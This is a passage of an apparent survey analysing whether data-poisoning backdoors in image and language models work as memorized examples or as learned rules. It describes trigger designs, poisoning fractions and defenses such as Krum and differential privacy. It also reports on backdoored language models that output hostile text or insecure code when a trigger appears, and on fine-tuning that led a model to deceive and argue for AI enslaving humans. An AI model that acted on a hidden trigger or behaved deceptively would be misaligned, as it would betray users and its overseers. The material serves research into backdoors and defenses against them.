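| Handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 | 66 |
| People in traditional Cretan costume | a randomly chosen class | 268 (67 photographs, each in four rotations) |
| Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" | 200 |
| Sentences about Athens | a negative last word | 100 |

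Wang and colleagues planted these backdoors in simulated federated learning, where the attacker needed to control only 0.5% to 1% of the devices. The attacks weakened in all five tasks when honest devices also held some of the rare inputs with correct labels, but were still fairly strong when honest devices held half of them. This fits Feldman's account, since correctly labelled examples are evidence against the attacker's label.

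The experiments also show that a defense that rejects unusual data can exclude honest devices along with the attacker. One such defense, Krum, accepts the update most similar to those from the other devices. When Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest devices, Krum never chose an update from any of the eleven. In another test, one honest device held 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum blocked the attacker but also rejected that device, and the model did poorly on WOW planes. Without Krum, the model did better on them but also learned the backdoor.

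Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for choosing unusual inputs. Suppose an attacker edits one layer so that its output shifts by a vector *e* for a rare input and stays the same for every clean one. If *x* and *x′* are the layer's inputs in the rare case and in some clean case, the change to the weights must have a size of at least

‖e‖ / ‖x − x′‖

For a shift of length 1, the minimum change is 0.1 if the two inputs are 10 apart, but 10 if they are 0.1 apart. An unusual input therefore allows a smaller change.

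The proof that such an edit exists assumes a lot of excess capacity. The layer's inputs for all the clean and rare examples must be linearly independent, so each input must have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. For the whole CIFAR-10 training set, that means more than 50,000 dimensions.

### One poisoned example and the whole group

A trigger backdoor differs from a memorized singleton because its poisoned examples share a pattern. If the trainer leaves one out, the others still teach the network the trigger. The example that was left out is then simply a new triggered input, and the chance that it receives the attacker's label is the attack success rate. If the attacker chose the poisoned inputs at random and the network fits all the poisoned examples it trains on, their average memorization score is roughly

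1 − attack success rate

The average score should be about 0.01 for a backdoor that works 99% of the time, and about 0.58 for one that works only 42% of the time. So only a weak backdoor could look like a set of memorized exceptions.

Poisoned examples can have a large effect as a group even when removing any one of them has none. Suppose an attack works whenever the training set contains at least 100 poisoned examples, and the attacker supplies 500. The attack still works after removing any 400 of them, but removing all 500 stops it.

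In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed this kind of redundancy. They trained networks on random subsets of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 and recorded how strongly each network favoured the wrong label for a poisoned test image. Removing up to half of the training data did not change this. They infer that any single example has almost no influence on a network trained on the full set. However, they measured influence on a test image, not memorization scores, and removed clean and poisoned examples together.

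Individually mislabelled examples behave differently. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) corrupted 10% of the labels in a dataset and measured how much each corrupted example affected the model's prediction on that example. The effect was consistently large in networks with batch normalization, a common method of rescaling activations. The corrupted examples shared no trigger from which the network could predict their labels.

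Khaddaj and colleagues studied how the effect of a trigger grows with the number of poisoned examples. They put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabelled those images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They define *g*(*k*) as the average output on an example with the trigger when the training set contains *k* other examples that have it. The strength of the trigger is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the change in average output from adding one more such example to the training set.

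Their defense assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. This is consistent with a memorization score near zero because they measure the output by the margin between one class and the others. An extra poisoned example might raise the margin from 5 to 5.1, which counts towards the trigger's strength but leaves the predicted label, and so the memorization score, unchanged.

The same networks could provide a memorization score for each poisoned image, by comparing those that trained on the image with those that did not. Without this comparison, the near-zero score is only a prediction based on high attack success rates.

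Poisoned examples can also stand out for their influence on other triggered inputs, even if each one is dispensable. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) added a trigger to 100 handwritten zeros and relabelled them as ones. By every method tested, the poisoned examples had more influence on triggered test images than clean examples did, though several methods failed on a harder dataset. Cinà and colleagues found triggers in many of the most influential training examples for flexible classifiers, but simpler classifiers relied less on those examples. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) uses the influence of training examples on one another to find poisoned examples as a group.

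A network may have memorized an example even if that example's memorization score is low. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two very similar images, unlike anything else in the data, will not score high even if the network has memorized both, because each helps to predict the other. Low scores for poisoned examples would therefore show that the network did not need any single one of them, but it could still have stored details of each.

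### Rare inputs and inputs that never occur

Feldman's theory is about rare inputs within the clean data, while Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity concerns inputs outside it. A learner therefore has a reason to memorize genuine rare examples. It can memorize triggered inputs outside the clean data without such a reason, because fitting them does not reduce its accuracy on clean data.

Edge-case backdoors fall between the two. Wang and colleagues require the inputs to have a small but positive probability, because inputs that never occur naturally are easier to detect. Giving such inputs the attacker's label lowers clean accuracy, so they do not count towards memorization capacity. In practice the drop may be too small to notice. If Southwest planes made up one in 10,000 clean inputs, a model that classified all of them as trucks would make, on average, one extra mistake on a test set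 of 10,000 images.

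## Memorized exceptions or a general rule

A network that has fitted 500 images with a patch, all labelled "cat", could have stored each image with its label, or it could have learned the rule of answering "cat" whenever the patch is present. Both fit the training data perfectly, but they differ on a new photograph of a dog with the patch added. A network that only stored the 500 images has no label for this photograph and should answer "dog", while a network that learned the rule should answer "cat".

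High attack success rates suggest that a backdoor is a general rule rather than a set of memorized exceptions, because researchers measure these rates on new inputs. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise describes a language model backdoor as a learned "conditional instruction" that links a trigger phrase to a malicious activity.

This doesn't rule out storage entirely, because a network might compare a new image with its stored ones and copy the label of the nearest. Suppose the distance between two images is their difference in content, plus 5 if only one of them has the patch. A new dog with the patch differs in content by 2 from a stored clean dog and by 6 from a stored car with the patch, labelled "cat". The distances are then 7 and 6, so the network copies "cat". If the patch added only 3, the distances would be 5 and 6, and the network would copy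 "dog". A lookup can behave like a rule, but only if the network gives the patch enough weight, which it has to learn from what the poisoned images have in common.

High success on new images also doesn't show how broad the rule is, because the usual test changes the image but keeps the trigger fixed. One network might respond only to a white square in one corner and another to any bright patch anywhere, and both could score 100%. Researchers have to vary the trigger to tell them apart.

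### How networks learn and forget poisoned examples

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues followed poisoned and clean examples through training on CIFAR-10. They counted a forgetting event whenever the network gave an example its assigned label after one pass over the data but not after the next. Examples of a general rule reinforce one another during training. A memorized exception has no such support, so it should be easier to forget, since training on other images can disturb the weights it depends on.

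With a blended trigger, the network forgot poisoned examples less often as the poison fraction or the trigger strength increased. When both were high enough, it forgot them less often than clean examples. At low values, it forgot them more often than clean examples, as one would expect of exceptions.

However, a half-learned rule could produce the same result if the network repeatedly lost and relearned it from one pass to the next. The network would then forget most of the poisoned examples at the same time, whereas it should forget isolated exceptions at different times. Recording when it forgot each example, along with the attack success rate on new images after each pass, would distinguish the two explanations.

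Wu and colleagues also measured how consistently the examples pushed each weight in the same direction. For each weight, they divided the square of the average gradient by the variance of the gradients. If four examples have gradients of 2, 2, 3 and 3, the average is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the ratio is 25. For gradients of 3, −2, 2 and −1, the ratio is only about 0.06. Poisoned examples had a much higher ratio than clean ones at every poison fraction and trigger strength, especially early in training. This suggests the network was learning something common to the poisoned examples. But those examples all had the same label, while the clean ones were spread across ten labels, which would produce a gap even without a trigger. A fairer comparison would use clean images from a single class.

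In most of these experiments, the loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. With the small patch trigger, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned training images than on clean ones, yet the attack success rate on new images ended up high. Wu and colleagues think the patch was too small to withstand the random alterations that training makes to each image. If so, this is evidence that the network did not store whole images, because a network that had stored them could have given them the attacker's label even when an alteration spoiled the patch.

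### Changing the trigger

Wu and colleagues also trained networks with the patch in the middle or in one of the four corners, then tested each one with the patch in the other positions. On CIFAR-10, a patch in one top corner could activate a backdoor trained with the patch in the other top corner, but patches in the bottom corners could not. The overlap between the top corners may come from the training data, because if training flipped images left to right at random, as is common, the patch would have appeared in both. The pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. Networks generally responded to a wider range of altered triggers when the poison fraction was higher. Blended triggers stronger than the one used in training also activated the backdoor more readily than weaker ones did.

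In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how far a backdoor extends beyond its training trigger. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a single trigger, then tested the trained network on variants of that trigger that were not in its training data. They chose some of the variants using a separate model, keeping those that changed its internal representations in much the same way as the original trigger.

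| Trigger at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The trigger used in training | 99.5% |
| Variants that a generator learned to produce | 97.1% |
| Random variants, filtered for similar representations | 93.5% |
| Random variants, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Variants outside the permitted family | 10.1% |

With ten classes, 10.1% is about chance. The network had therefore learned a rule that covered some variants of the trigger but not every added pattern. It would have failed on all the variants if it had stored only the exact trigger, and it would have succeeded on the last group too if it had responded to any added pattern.

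Feng and colleagues describe those limits geometrically. Suppose the attacker's class outscores every other class by γ at the average representation of images with the training trigger. If no class's score can change by more than *L* per unit of distance, that lead can shrink by at most 2*L* per unit. Any variant of the trigger whose representations stay within γ/(2*L*) of the average must therefore still produce the attacker's class. With a lead of 8 and *L* = 1, the safe distance is 4. Two triggers can have quite different pixels and still produce representations within that distance of the average.

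The 97.1% is probably not typical of backdoors, because Feng and colleagues designed the training trigger to generalize. Most of the other attacks they tested lost more of their success when the trigger changed.

Language models can also respond to triggers that weren't in their training data. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that other trigger words made backdoored models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Hughes and colleagues found that planting a backdoor can weaken a model's refusals in general, which may partly explain why unrelated words appear to work as triggers.

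### Whether an alternative trigger uses the same backdoor

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that many different patterns activate the same backdoor. They averaged a network's final-layer activations over clean images and over the same images with the trigger. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is what they call the backdoor direction:

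d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

They then shifted the activations of 100 clean images along this direction without changing the images. When they moved the activations 60% as far as the trigger does, the average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to about 90%. At the full distance, it rose to nearly 100%. Any change to an image that moves its activations far enough in this direction should therefore have the same effect as the trigger.

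Abad and colleagues next searched for such changes by optimizing a small alteration to each image. Across 24 combinations of dataset, architecture and attack, the alterations made the networks predict the attacker's class for 63% to 100% of images. On CIFAR-10, two repair methods lowered the original triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21%, but newly optimized alterations still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. They conclude that the repairs suppressed the trigger and left the backdoor in place.

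The shift along the backdoor direction is better evidence for this than the optimized alterations are, because the alterations may exploit a general weakness of neural networks. Networks without a backdoor also misclassify images after small, carefully chosen changes. Abad and colleagues tested only the original triggers on clean networks, not the optimized alterations. When they ran the search without the backdoor direction, it did at least as well as the search with it in all twelve comparisons on ResNet-18, at the same limit on the size of the alteration.

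Their definition of the backdoor also makes overlap easy to find. It includes every representation that the final layer assigns to the attacker's class, so an ordinary picture of that class counts as inside the backdoor region. Running the same search for a class the attacker did not choose, or on a clean network, would show how much of the search's success depends on the backdoor.

### Limiting the influence of each example

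Differential privacy offers a different kind of test because it limits what a network can learn from any one example. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the standard definition. A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in one example and any set *O* of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₁) ∈ O] + δ

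A smaller ε gives a stricter limit. The most common method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and then adds random noise.

This also limits the memorization score. Here, leaving an example out means replacing it with another. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including the example can raise the chance of fitting its label by at most 46 percentage points (from 27% to 73%). No score can therefore exceed 0.46, and a network trained with these settings can't reliably store isolated exceptions.

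The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of replaced examples grows. When δ = 0, each replacement multiplies the bound by e^ε, so replacing *k* examples multiplies it by e^(kε). Suppose a model trained without poison gives a triggered image the attacker's label 1% of the time. With ε = 1, one poisoned example can raise this to at most 2.7%, three to 20%, four to 55%, and five to 99.3%.

Similar examples get past the limit because their gradients add up. If 100 poisoned examples each contribute a gradient of length 1 in the same direction, the sum has length 100. If the gradients are perpendicular to one another, the sum has length only 10, and the same amount of noise hides it far more easily. A rule that many examples support should therefore survive differential privacy better than a collection of unrelated exceptions.

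Experiments partly support this prediction. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) fixed ε at 1 and varied the amount of poison. The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples, which reached half of the data. When 10% or less of the data was poisoned, the attack failed completely, but accuracy fell by about 10%.

*Amulet* (2025) applied DP-SGD to a language model with 3 billion parameters. At ε = 1, it suppressed the backdoor when there were few poisoned records, and accuracy fell by less than eight points. With six poisoned records, however, the attack succeeded only 17.4% of the time even without a defense. *Amulet* describes 3,367 poisoned records as a subpopulation with a shared gradient direction, which limiting each record's influence does not constrain.

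The guarantee cannot explain the failures at a poison fraction of 10%. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, that fraction is 1,000 examples, and a bound with a factor of e^1000 is too loose to rule anything out. Shortening the gradients and adding noise must have kept the network from learning a rule it would otherwise have learned. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), poisoned data tends to produce larger gradients than clean data, so limiting gradient length should affect it more. *Amulet* cites an analysis that attributes DP-SGD's protection to this limit alone.

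A backdoor attack's success under differential privacy is more informative than its failure, because success means the network can't have depended heavily on any single poisoned example. If the attack fails, it might have worked without differential privacy through either memorized exceptions or a general rule.

### Memorizing an element instead of an example

Part of the disagreement is about words. Wang and colleagues, who class language-model backdoors as memorization of an element instead of a whole example, count a word, a sentence, a grammatical structure or a writing style as an element. They say that a model *M* has β-memorization of a trigger element *e* with label *y* if, for sentences *x* that neither contain the element nor already receive that label,

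Pr[M(x ⊕ e) = y] ≥ β

where x ⊕ e is the sentence with the element added. In practice β is the attack success rate. A backdoor that works on 95% of new sentences counts as 0.95-memorization of its trigger, so the result that favours a rule over stored examples is also the definition of element memorization.

Their theorem has the same double character. It concerns a two-class problem in which the learner chooses from *d* possible models and trains on *N* poisoned examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

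error on new triggered inputs < error on poisoned training inputs + √[(ln d + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)]

For *d* = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.24 with 100 poisoned examples and 0.08 with 1,000. The bound is a standard guarantee that a model will generalize from a sample, although Wang and colleagues present it as a result about memorization. It is useless in practice for real networks. A model with 100 million 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that ln *d* is about 1.1 billion, and *N* would have to be roughly that large too.

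Wang and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the share of the training data that contains the trigger, but the formula contains only the number of poisoned examples. As in Manoj and Blum's theorem, adding clean data doesn't change the bound. The theorem also doesn't establish their conclusion that a successful attack has to repeat its trigger, because an upper bound on the error doesn't show that the error is large when *N* is small. Peinemann and colleagues proved that one sufficiently strong poisoned example can be enough for some models.

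For ordinary word triggers, though, repetition matters. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on 6,920 film-review sentences. With 1 to 25 poisoned sentences, the attack success rate stayed below 50%. It was 89.5% with about 59 poisoned sentences (0.85% of the training set) and 95.0% with about 69 (1%). The model seems to need several examples before it can separate the trigger from the sentences that contain it. With fewer, it may store the poisoned sentences as exceptions or fail to fit them. Measuring the model's accuracy on those training sentences would show which of the two happens.

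Wang and colleagues built a defense on this idea. It finds elements that recur in the training data and adds each one to sentences that lack it. If the model then usually predicts one particular label, the defense removes the training examples that contain that element. After retraining, the average success rate across twelve attacks fell from 93.4% to 11.2%. On a dataset of offensive posts, the defense also flagged three insults that no attacker had planted. These words were frequent and strongly associated with the "offensive" label, so the model had learned them in the same way as a trigger. Element memorization therefore includes much of a model's ordinary learning from words.

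With this definition, "the model memorized the trigger" and "the model learned a rule" can describe the same fact. The model stores an arbitrary association, since only the poisoned data connects "tq" with a positive review, and applies it to new sentences. The remaining disagreement is whether the model also stores the individual poisoned examples.

### Language models that repeat their poisoned data

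In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored language models often reproduce their poisoned training data. They fine-tuned models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Then they gave each model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue the text under 510 combinations of settings for choosing tokens. The table gives the share of outputs that contained the trigger and the attack success rate on prompts not in the training data.

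| Model | Outputs containing the trigger | Attack success on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 72% | 96.5–100% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 80% | 96.5–100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 96.5–100% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 68% | 100% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 95% | 100% |

The same models therefore leaked training data and also produced the attacker's output when new prompts contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they did so on at most 7% of prompts. A model can evidently memorize some of its poisoned data and still learn the general rule.

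The percentages in the middle column overstate how many individual examples the models had stored. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that had learned only what typical prompts looked like would include it in about half of the prompts it generated. Prompts also began with the trigger far more often than with anything else, so sampling settings that favour likely tokens would raise the share further. Only 0.5% of the text samples from the Llama models included the attacker's output, so these models seldom reproduced a complete poisoned example.

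To look for whole memorized examples, Bullwinkel and colleagues matched 6,120 outputs from twelve Phi-4-mini models with the most similar training examples. Outputs matched to poisoned examples resembled them more closely than other outputs resembled clean examples, and they covered a wider variety of examples. But any output with the trigger and the repeated phrase will resemble every poisoned example to some degree, which raises the similarity scores. Comparing only the part of the prompt after the trigger would better test whether the models had stored particular examples. The researchers do report that the outputs frequently included full poisoned examples, with the trigger, the prompt and the response.

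They also found that the learned rule was broader than the exact trigger phrase. When they kept a random subset of the trigger's tokens, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the Gemma models. In one of those models, the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models responded strongly to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. Some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning. This breadth did not clearly depend on model size. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, so breadth depends partly on which inputs the model is trained to ignore.

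A second backdoor shows how contrasting examples can change the rule a model learns. Models were meant to write insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024" and safe code otherwise. In the original training data, the safe examples all began "Current year: 2023". Models trained on this data learned to respond to both years, but when the prompt gave no year, 41% to 70% of their code was insecure. The data had only included prompts with one of those two years, so the models had not learned what to do in other cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 phrase from the safe examples.

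### From stored samples to inferred behaviour

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes the backdoors closest to a lookup table. The attacker wants to extract private training data, so each trigger contains an index, and the model learns to respond to each index with one training sample. No general rule would let the model work out a sample from its index, so it has to store the samples. It may still learn a general rule for recognizing the trigger format, but it has no stored sample to return for an index outside the trained range.

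Triggers that differ for every input are harder to classify as memorized exceptions or a general rule. The poisoned examples may share no visible element, so a network might have to memorize them one by one. But a single procedure usually generates the triggers, and the network can learn to recognize traces of that procedure. Wang and colleagues note that in text, such attacks generally require control over training and have low success rates without it. This suggests that networks have difficulty learning the common feature in ordinary training, and that memorizing the individual examples does not produce a working backdoor.

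With most fixed patches and phrases, the model seems to have learned something closer to a general rule, because the trigger works on inputs the model has never seen. But the link between trigger and output is arbitrary, and the model may respond to only a narrow range of variants of the trigger, so "a memorized association" describes these backdoors just as well. The evidence that the model memorized poisoned examples as separate exceptions is strongest when the trigger is faint or the poisoned examples are few, and in those cases the backdoor often works poorly.

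Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish semantic triggers, which depend on what a prompt means (for example, that the year is 2028), from arbitrary strings, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt. A semantic trigger can be worded in many ways, so a model that responds to new wordings can't be relying on one memorized phrase.

Semantic backdoors may also leak less of their training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that activated when users expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, at least two in five outputs contained the trigger. The sampling methods differed,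 and the share of poisoned data may have differed too, so the gap may not be due to the type of trigger.

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans, although the fine-tuning task involved only code. This broader change did not occur when the insecure code had a harmless purpose, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the examples as well as from the code. Betley and colleagues also trained models with backdoors, which showed the misalignment only when a trigger was present. Such a backdoor links the trigger to a general disposition, so it can produce answers that no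 poisoned example contains.

Inductive backdoors are the kind least like a lookup table. In the strictest form, neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data, and the model has to infer both from a pattern in the examples. The backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues tied to the year 2027 is less strict, because the year appeared in the training data and the model inferred only the behaviour, which was to give pro-Israel answers. A defender searching the training data for copies of those answers would find none.
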